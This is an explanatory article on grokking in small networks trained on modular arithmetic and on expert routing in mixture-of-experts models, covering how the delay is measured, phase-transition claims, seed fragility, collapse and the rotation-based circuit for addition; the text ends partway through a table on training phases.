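# Grokking and expert routing: delayed generalisation and its traces inside neural networks

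## What is grokking, and what is a mixture-of-experts model?

Grokking, also called delayed generalisation, is when a neural network fits its training examples early, keeps doing badly on examples it has not seen, and then becomes good at those too, often many thousands of training steps later. It is clearest in small networks trained on small arithmetic tasks.

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. A small component called the router chooses which experts to use. Many large language models use this design because it lets them have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

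Anyone with access to the model can record the router's choices at any point in training, so those choices might show generalisation as it forms, while the usual scores are still flat.

### One run on addition modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 wraps around at 97, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. For example, 60 + 50 is 110, and subtracting 97 leaves 13. Two numbers from 0 to 96 form 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, and each pair has one right answer out of 97. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, sampled 1,882 of these pairs, or 20%, as a training set and held out the other 7,527 as a test set. The network learns only from the training set, so its accuracy on the test set shows whether it has learned the rule or just the examples.

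For every pair, the network outputs a probability for each of the 97 answers. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right answer gets the highest probability. Training lowers a smoother quantity called the loss. Here the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over pairs. The loss is 0 if the network puts probability 1 on every right answer, and ln 97, about 4.57, if it spreads its probability evenly, which gives an accuracy of about 1%. At each training step, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Manir and Rupa used the whole training set at every step, so in their runs one step is also one epoch, a full pass through the training data.

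Most grokking experiments add weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In its simplest form the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∇L

where w is a weight, η the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay and ∇L the slope of the loss. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a common setting in this field, the factor in front of w is 0.999. A weight that the loss did nothing to maintain would halve in about 690 steps. Large weights survive only where the loss keeps rebuilding them.

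In Manir and Rupa's baseline run, a small feed-forward network got every training pair right by step 1,000. Its test accuracy then stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps. It crossed 99% at step 33,000 and was 99.35% when the run ended at step 400,000. The whole run took about ten minutes on a laptop's graphics card.

Manir and Rupa describe 19.9% as near chance, although blind guessing would score about 1%. The gap probably arises because the network adds together the internal codes of the two numbers, so 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 produce the same signal. The training set contains a fifth of all pairs, so about a fifth of the test pairs appear there in reverse order. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would therefore score roughly 20%.

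A grokking result from a single seed, the random starting point of a training run, is weak evidence about timing. With four other seeds, the same network crossed 99% at steps 22,000, 28,000 and 212,000, and in one case did not cross it within the 400,000 steps.

### The original experiments

The phenomenon got its name from the OpenAI paper *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). "To grok", coined by Robert Heinlein in his novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, means to understand something thoroughly. The paper covers twelve operations. Nine, including addition, subtraction, division and polynomials such as x² + xy + y², act on numbers modulo 97. The other three act on S₅, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a random fraction of all possible equations and tested it on the rest. They represented every number or permutation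 as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4.

Their network was a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, here the symbols of an equation, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. Their transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

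The best-known curve in the paper shows division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level. This delay is an extreme case. Power and colleagues chose the conditions to make the effect stark, switching off weight decay and allowing ten times their usual number of steps.

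Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a more ordinary case of grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. The model fitted the training set early but generalised only after around 10,000 epochs. Runs with five different random seeds all showed this pattern.

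Generalisation takes much longer with less training data. On composition in S₅, with between 25% and 30% of the equations in the training set, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. Compounded over five points, that multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so the longer delay came almost entirely from later generalisation. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise more or less together and there is little grokking. On some operations, the network never generalised within the allotted steps. On x³ + xy² + y, it only memorised the training set, even with 95% of the equations.

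Another experiment in the same paper deliberately gave some training equations wrong answers. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 errors did little harm to generalisation. These networks evidently had more than enough capacity to memorise the training data, so a lack of capacity did not force them to find the rule.

Weight decay helped most among the training changes that Power and colleagues compared on S₅. With it, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise within 100,000 steps as it did with most of the alternatives. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together generalised sooner with stronger weight decay. They generalised on addition after an average of about 13,000 steps at a weight decay of 1.0, about 45,000 at 0.2 and about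 98,000 at 0.1, but never did so without weight decay.

Nanda and colleagues likewise found no grokking without regularisation, the general term for weight decay and similar restraints on a network. But the million-step division run had no weight decay, and it generalised. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also describes runs on addition modulo 97 that overfitted for a long time without weight decay and then slowly generalised. Weight decay therefore does not seem to be strictly necessary, at least in some set-ups, though without it generalisation can take longer than any reasonable run.

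More weight decay is not always better. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small networks on a toy task with strings of 1s and 0s, and describe what happens as weight decay increases. With too little, the network memorises its training examples but does not generalise. A moderate amount produces grokking. With more, training and test loss fall together, without the delay, and with too much the network learns nothing. The addition runs in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* are consistent with this. At a weight decay of 1 the networks overfitted before they generalised, and at 2 they generalised without a marked overfitting phase. A change in training that eliminates grokking can therefore be an improvement, if the network still generalises but does so without the delay.

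### Defining the delay

The delay is the number of steps between two events:

delay = t_test − t_train

Here t_train is the first step at which training accuracy reaches a stated threshold, and t_test is the first step at which test accuracy reaches a stated threshold of its own. Manir and Rupa set both thresholds at 99%. In their baseline run t_train = 1,000 and t_test = 33,000, so the delay is 32,000 steps. (Their table of results by seed puts the same two events at 2,000 and 34,000, which leaves the delay unchanged.)

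The length of the delay in grokking depends on the accuracy threshold used to measure it. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes a run on addition modulo 17 in which training accuracy reached 100% at about step 400. Test accuracy passed 50% at about step 7,000 and 90% at about step 10,500, so the delay was roughly 6,600 steps with the lower threshold and 10,100 with the higher one. The delay might not have been measurable with a 99% threshold, because test accuracy ended between 96% and 99%.

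Studies also differ in how they define and time grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) counts a network as having grokked once its test accuracy holds at 98% for three evaluations in a row, but dates grokking to the step at which test accuracy first reached 90%, in order to capture the onset. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires test accuracy to first pass 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. Some papers count steps from the start of training, and others from the point at which the network fits the training data. The difference is small when fitting takes 1,000 steps out of 33,000, but larger when fitting is slow.

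A run that never generalises has no delay to measure, and averages tend to leave it out. Manir and Rupa's baseline network has a mean delay of 72,000 steps, but this covers only four of its five seeds, and one run at 210,000 steps pulls the mean far above the other three. They list the failed run next to the mean. A method that shortened the average delay but made more runs fail would look good if judged only by the mean.

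An overfitted network does well on training data and poorly on test data. Grokking starts with overfitting, but further training ends it. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model or its training run grows. Power and colleagues suspect that grokking is different, because in their runs the second fall in loss came long after the network had fitted its training data, and accuracy never dipped on the way. In the division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so the network was placing less and less probability on the right answers for most of the time before it improved. The eventual jump may be less abrupt than it looks on an accuracy plot.

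### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with several, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, describes layers with up to thousands of experts, only a few of which run for each example.

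Call the token's vector h and suppose that the layer has N experts. The router is usually a single grid of learned weights that turns h into N scores, s₁(h) to s_N(h), one per expert. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ(h) = exp(sᵢ(h)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(h))

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values, a step known as top-k selection, and runs only those. Its output is their weighted sum,

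y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

where the sum covers the k chosen experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is its weight. In Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, and in many later models, gᵢ is simply pᵢ. The softmax covers all N experts there, so the weights of the chosen ones add up to less than 1. Other designs rescale them to sum to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and vectors have just two entries. The scores and outputs below are invented for illustration.

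| Expert | Router score | Softmax value | Chosen | Expert's output | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.237 | yes | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.474, 0.237) |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.032 | no | not computed | none |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.644 | yes | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.644, −0.322) |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.087 | no | not computed | none |

The layer's output is y = (1.118, −0.085). The layer does not run experts 2 and 4 for this token, but it may well run them for the next one.

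Suppose training then raises expert 4's score from 0.0 to 1.1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Expert 4 replaces expert 1 in the chosen set, so the token goes through a different set of weights. A gradual change in the router has produced an all-or-nothing change in the path. Expert 3 is still the token's top expert, however, so any measure of routing changes has to specify whether it tracks the top expert or the whole chosen set.

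A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters are all its weights, while its active parameters are those used to process a given token. OLMoE, an openly published language model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) gives the model's size as 6.9 billion total parameters and 1.3 billion active. The active share is 19%, higher than the 12.5% of experts used, because parts such as attention run for every token. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) reports that Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts per layer, activates 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. The number of active parameters largely determines the computation per token, but all the parameters must be held in memory.

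Total size also matters for memorisation. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares mixture-of-experts language models with dense ones, which use all their weights for every token, when both are trained repeatedly on the same text. At 80 million active parameters, the mixture-of-experts models got clearly worse after four repetitions and the dense models after eight. By 32 repetitions the dense models were ahead. The harm from repetition correlated with total parameters rather than active ones. Grokking experiments repeat their data thousands of times, so a mixture-of-experts network in such an experiment may be more prone to memorisation than its active size would suggest, although results from web text may not carry over to arithmetic.

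### Keeping the experts busy

A router left to itself may send most tokens to a few favourites and leave the other experts idle. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term in the training loss that grows as the traffic becomes more uneven. In the version from Fedus and colleagues, it is

α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where the sum covers all N experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch whose top choice is expert i, Pᵢ is the average softmax value that the router assigns to expert i over the batch, and α sets the strength of the term. With four experts and perfectly even traffic, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, so N · Σ fᵢPᵢ comes to 1. If every token in the batch had the router scores in the table above, expert 3 would be the top choice each time, f₃ would be 1 and P₃ would be 0.644, and the same expression would come to about 2.58. With α at 0.01, the value that Fedus and colleagues settled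 on, the penalty rises from 0.010 to about 0.026.

The fraction fᵢ is a count, so it gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, but Pᵢ varies smoothly with the router's weights. Because the two are multiplied, the busiest expert has the steepest slope on its Pᵢ, and training lowers the router's preference for that expert most. The term must also stay small enough not to overwhelm the main task. Fedus and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01 because it balanced the load quickly without disturbing the training loss.

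The load-balancing loss is an example of an auxiliary objective: a term added to the main training loss to push a network towards some chosen property. OLMoE has two of them. Muennighoff and colleagues trained it on

L = L_CE + α L_LB + β L_RZ

that is, the cross-entropy, plus a load-balancing term with weight 0.01, plus a term with weight 0.001 that discourages very large router scores. Developers thus already steer routing as a matter of course. They do it for even use of the experts and for stable training, which is a different aim from earlier generalisation.

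Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, put such a layer into a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, with four experts, one expert per token and a load-balancing loss. Logging the router's choices alongside the accuracy curves in a run like this would show whether routing changes when the network groks. It might not, since Jha and colleagues found that routers in their language models settled early in training. If routing does change, the next question is whether it changes while test accuracy is still flat, so that it could be used to predict generalisation. Another is whether intervening on the router can make generalisation arrive sooner.

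## How sudden is the jump in test accuracy, and how reliably does it occur?

People who call grokking sudden may mean that test accuracy rises steeply, that test loss falls steeply, or that the mechanism producing the right answers forms quickly during training. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Most published curves show accuracy. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that an effect counts as more grokking-like when the jump is more abrupt, "at least under a particular metric such as accuracy".

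### Steep accuracy from steady improvement

The margin on a test pair is the network's score for the right answer minus its highest score for any wrong answer. The network gets the pair right when the margin is above 0. Suppose the average margin rises by 1 every 1,000 steps, and the margins of individual pairs follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that only one wrong answer scores high enough to noticeably affect the loss, so the loss on a pair with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). These invented numbers give the following run.

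| Step | Average margin | Test accuracy | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 2,000 | −4 | 0% | 4.02 |
| 4,000 | −2 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 5,000 | −1 | 2% | 1.34 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 7,000 | 1 | 98% | 0.34 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 100% | 0.14 |
| 12,000 | 6 | 100% | 0.00 |

Test accuracy rises from 2% to 98% in 2,000 of the 12,000 steps, although the margin rises at a constant rate throughout. By the time accuracy rises above zero, the loss has already fallen by more than three quarters. With half the scatter, the jump would take 1,000 steps.

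Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a real case of this kind. They trained a linear model to copy another linear model from random examples, and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold ε. Accuracy then depends only on the loss L:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is a standard S-shaped function. Accuracy reaches about 95% when the loss falls to ε/4. Both losses shrink smoothly, but late in training the test loss is a fixed multiple of the training loss. If the input has 0.9 dimensions per training example, their formula puts that multiple at about 380, so the test loss reaches the threshold much later. Nothing else happens at that moment. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy".

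Their explanation does not carry over directly to modular arithmetic, where test loss can rise for a long time before it falls, and the fall can be steep. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 10. Its test loss stayed near 2.30, the value for random guessing among ten answers, for a few hundred epochs and then dropped sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some apparent jumps but not all of them, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

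A steep fall in loss does not show that the mechanism formed at that moment. In the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed, it formed gradually, starting while test accuracy was still flat. Internal change can also continue after the jump. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that, at the step where test accuracy rises, measures of the complexity of a network's internal representations were about three to five times higher than their final values. Measuring a network only at the jump may therefore capture an unfinished solution.

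### The effect of the time axis

In the original division run, most of the rise in test accuracy came between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. The rise looks abrupt on a logarithmic time axis, which gives each tenfold increase the same width, because it fills only the last sixth of a plot that begins at step 1. It looks slow on an ordinary axis, where it takes up as much as nine tenths of the plot.

A logarithmic axis can also make a delay look longer. In Manir and Rupa's baseline run, the delay lasts from step 1,000 to step 33,000. This takes up 8% of a linear axis that ends at step 400,000, but 27% of a logarithmic axis that runs from step 1 to the same end point.

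Fitting a curve measures steepness in a way that does not depend on how the plot looks. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fitted the same S-shaped function to training and test accuracy and compared the slopes at the two midpoints. They did this for Levi and colleagues' linear model and for a small network that learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In both settings, the longer the delay relative to the time needed to fit the training data, the more gradually test accuracy rose. This is a short workshop paper with only two toy settings, but it gives a reason to treat a long delay and a sudden jump as separate properties.

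### Is grokking a phase transition?

Water turning to vapour is a phase transition, an abrupt change of state that occurs when a control parameter, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Any finite system changes smoothly if examined closely enough, and a true jump or kink exists only in the limit of infinite size. To support the claim that a neural network undergoes a phase transition, researchers therefore need a control parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two states (the order parameter), and measurements at several sizes, since a steep curve at one size is not enough. The change should sharpen around a fixed critical value as the system grows.

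Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran this test on addition modulo p. They used p as the size and the fraction of pairs in the training set as the control parameter. Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal representations are in a few directions. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the top five directions to the variance in all the others. They trained a two-layer transformer with 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes and ten training fractions, for a total of 6,500 runs.

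As p grew, the change in the order parameter sharpened around a training fraction of about 0.39. Bi and colleagues then computed a statistic from physics, the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where m is the order parameter and the brackets mean an average over seeds. If there is a real transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same control value. They did so approximately. In a denser follow-up with primes up to 397, the crossings moved to about 0.42 and lay closer together. The variation between seeds also kept growing with p, and a formula for unlimited growth fitted it clearly better than one that levels off.

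This is good evidence for a sharp boundary in how much training data the network needs. It reveals little about how suddenly test accuracy rises during training, because Bi and colleagues measured the networks at the end of training. They also could not determine whether the transition is first-order, meaning that the system jumps between two distinct states, or continuous.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order transition mathematically. It occurs as the amount of data, the noise or the network's width changes, not as training proceeds. Past the critical point, some neurons have aligned with the rule and others have not, much as droplets coexist with vapour. But the approximation used in the derivation removes the gap between training and test performance, so the theory describes how features form but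 does not explain why generalisation comes late.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also claims first-order transitions, in a simplified model. In this model, the network stays in a poor state until noise from training on a random part of the data at each step pushes it out. The logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate. Such noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Manir and Rupa, and Nanda and colleagues, used the whole training set at every step and their networks still grokked.

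Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, places the transition in training time. Across eight model sizes, Wang reports that the effective dimensionality of the gradients rises from below 1 to above 1 as generalisation begins. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), Zhang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and liken grokking to the slow settling of glass. In their account, the network drifts towards generalising solutions that were accessible all along, and it moves slowly because gradients are weak once the training loss is low. Bi and colleagues point out that these accounts are incompatible and have not yet been tested against each other. That grokking is a phase transition remains a hypothesis, and the evidence is strongest for a transition that occurs as the amount of data changes.

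### How often networks grok

Manir and Rupa varied depth, architecture, weight decay and the activation function, the non-linear step between layers (commonly GELU, ReLU or tanh). All the runs below use addition modulo 97, with 20% of the pairs in the training set. The transformer and the four-layer GELU feed-forward network of width 512 had 600,000 training steps, and the other feed-forward networks had 400,000.

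| Network | Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay of those runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, GELU, width 256 | 0.002 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 layers, GELU, width 256 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 layers, GELU, width 512, with shortcut connections | 0.002 | 3 of 5 | 33,333 |
| 4 layers, GELU, width 512 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 4 layers, ReLU, width 512 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
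| 4 layers, tanh, width 512 | 0.0005 | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |
| 1-layer transformer, width 512 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 50,800 |

The four-layer runs never reached 99% accuracy on the training data, so they failed before grokking could start. Manir and Rupa take this failure as a sign that deeper networks need stabilising, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth. With greater width, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay, a four-layer GELU network grokked on every seed.

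Using few seeds also produced a misleading optimum for weight decay. In a sweep with three seeds per setting, the transformer grokked fastest at a weight decay of 5.0, with a mean delay of 24,000 steps. When Manir and Rupa ran that setting with five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as with five seeds at a weight decay of 1.0.

Ootani used many more seeds, which was practical because the transformer has only 11,856 parameters. The training started from a published model that had learned from a little web text, and continued on arithmetic for up to 1,500 epochs. A run counted as grokked if its test accuracy ever reached 70%. Test accuracy lagged only slightly behind training accuracy, so the study is better evidence of whether generalisation occurs than of how long it is delayed.

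In Ootani's experiments on addition modulo 10, with 80% of the pairs in the training set, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. (Ootani reports ten seeds per setting, which cannot produce 27%. The figure matches 81 of 300 runs in a larger experiment at the same weight decay.) Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. On (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, none of ten runs grokked with about 8% of the possible inputs in the training set, four did with 20%, and all ten did with 30%.

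In the larger experiment, Ootani tested how fragile individual outcomes are by training 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The number of runs that grokked hardly changed, from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds switched outcome. Moving from a processor to a graphics card changed the number from 86 to 85 out of 100, but 19 seeds switched. The seed therefore does not fully determine the outcome, and a comparison based on one run per condition can show an effect that is not there.

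In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) repeated the weight-decay experiment with networks trained from scratch for up to 15,000 epochs. The rule for counting a run as grokked was stricter, requiring at least 70% test accuracy on two consecutive evaluations. At a weight decay of 0.01, 10 of 12 runs grokked at the original network size, compared with about a quarter before. The longer training limit is one likely reason, though the starting weights and other details also changed. At the same weight decay, 8 of 12 networks with 1 million parameters grokked, and 1 of 12 with 50 million. At weight decays of 0.1 and 0.3, every run grokked at all three sizes. Ootani concludes that the earlier decline under strong weight decay depended on the original training set-up. That may be right, but the earlier failure was at a weight decay of 1.0, which the new experiment did not test.

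### Generalisation can disappear again

Most definitions of grokking require test accuracy only to cross a threshold, or to stay above it briefly, but in some networks it later falls back below. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) compares two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW is the usual choice in this field. Muon is newer and rescales its updates to weight matrices, so they stay large even when gradients are tiny.

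One study trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, checked accuracy every 100 steps, and counted a run as having grokked after five consecutive checks at 95% or more. Over five seeds at the selected settings, the median time to grokking was 5,400 steps with the Muon optimiser and 8,300 with AdamW. After grokking, every Muon run fell below 95% again, on 137 to 321 of roughly 950 checks, with a low of 16.27%. Four of the five AdamW runs also fell below 95%, but on only one or two checks each.

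The collapsed networks still had the internal features needed for the task. In five collapses that Janati and colleagues examined closely, the damage came from a single update to the final layer, which turns those features into answers. The previous version of that layer still worked on the updated features. New final layers, fitted only to training examples, restored test accuracy to 98.2–100% in collapsed networks.

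Rounding errors were part of the cause, because they distort the gradient of the training loss when that loss is almost zero. With a more accurate calculation, training and test accuracy did not collapse together in any of the five runs by step 100,000. However, four further runs that combined the accurate calculation with an added normalisation step still collapsed, this time through updates to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols.

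Collapse also occurs with optimizers other than Muon. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a large fall in test accuracy long after grokking in a feed-forward network and a modular-addition model. Weight decay reduced the fall in the feed-forward network. The earlier *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports a severe decline without weight decay, but only a slight dip followed by a plateau with it.

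### What a study of timing needs to report

A timing result is hard to interpret without knowing the number of seeds, the thresholds for training and test accuracy, and whether a single crossing is enough. In his follow-up study, Ootani found four runs whose peak test accuracy appeared to beat the best score that their training data made possible. This happened by chance, because the test set had only 30 items and each peak was the highest of about 150 evaluations. Requiring the network to stay above the threshold reduces this problem, and reporting the lowest accuracy after the crossing shows whether performance later collapsed.

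The interval between evaluations limits the precision of any timing. The times in Manir and Rupa's tables are all multiples of 2,000 steps. If they evaluated only every 2,000 steps, each delay could be wrong by almost that much in either direction. An error of that size hardly matters for a delay of 32,000 steps, but it could hide an internal change that comes 500 steps before the rise in test accuracy.

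Runs that never grok need to stay in the analysis. Statisticians call them censored, because we know only that any grokking would take longer than the training budget allowed. In the table above, tanh has a slightly shorter mean delay than ReLU (188,000 steps against 196,800) only because the mean leaves out the three tanh runs that failed. A median can include failed runs as long as they are fewer than half. For the two-layer network, the median delay over all five seeds is 32,000 steps, less than half the mean for the four that grokked.

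A study should also give its training budget, since a small change in it can alter the success rate. In Ootani's follow-up, one harder version of addition encoded digits differently in the two input positions. Seven of 12 networks of the smallest size grokked on it within 15,000 epochs, but the estimated median time was 14,200, so fewer than half would have grokked within 14,000.

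## What changes inside a network that groks?

Modular addition is the task for which researchers can most fully explain what changes inside a network that groks. Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm its weights implement. The network represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation. A full turn brings a point back to where it started, just as modular arithmetic wraps around to zero.

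### Addition as rotation

Let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding represents the input a by a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). It represents b in the same way.
2. The attention step and the feed-forward network multiply these coordinates and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
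   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the maximum value of a cosine.

If p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, each number is 72° further round the circle than the last. So 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which are the coordinates of the number 2, at 144°.

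| Candidate c | Position of c | Angle between c and 144° | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 216° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 288° | 144° | −0.81 |

A single frequency gives the right answer a clear lead over the others when there are five candidates, but almost none when there are 113. At k = 14, the answer 8 places away from the right one scores 0.998, and every other frequency has some wrong answer that scores just as high. The network therefore adds waves of several frequencies. At k = 35, the answer 8 places away scores −0.990, which nearly cancels its high score at k = 14. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

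Attention does part of the multiplication in step 2. It multiplies the information it moves by a weight, and both can depend on the inputs. Two of the network's four attention heads, units that work in parallel, multiply waves of a single frequency in this way. The other two mainly make the waves larger.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised the loss, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The output layer uses ten directions from the feed-forward network, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27 when those ten were blocked, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. These edits are stronger evidence than the presence of waves in the weights, because they show that the answers depend on the waves. Networks trained from four other seeds used the same algorithm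 with three or four frequencies each, which varied by seed.

### Variants of the algorithm

Networks differ in how they combine a and b. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction determines the answer. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for each answer as

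|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the example with p = 5, the extra factor is 0.81, which shrinks the scores to 0.81, 0.25 and −0.65, but 2 still has the highest score. If the two points lie almost opposite each other on the circle, the factor is close to 0 and the scores barely differ. Using several frequencies helps here too, since points that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

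*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In one pizza network, a neuron that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 places to either side. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough group of numbers like these, and combining the groups leaves one answer.

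Other recent work extends the result to more architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a small set of frequencies in networks that read their input one symbol at a time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a majority vote among waves in two-layer networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) corrects one detail, finding that the input weights of its ReLU networks form nearly square waves rather than smooth sines. Waves whose angles add up thus appear in many networks, but the exact operations differ.

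None of this explains why training finds a solution built from waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that can represent this Fourier solution will not necessarily learn it, and tries to derive which solution the network learns from the statistics of the training data.

### Following the circuit through training

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the circuit in the trained network, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They defined two progress measures, which are computed from a network's internals and track a circuit as it forms, while accuracy is still flat.

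- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the network's scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. If it is low, the circuit can solve the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the training loss after deleting only the key frequencies. If it is low, the network fits its training examples by other means, mainly memorisation. If it is high, the network relies on the circuit even for examples it has seen.

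In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

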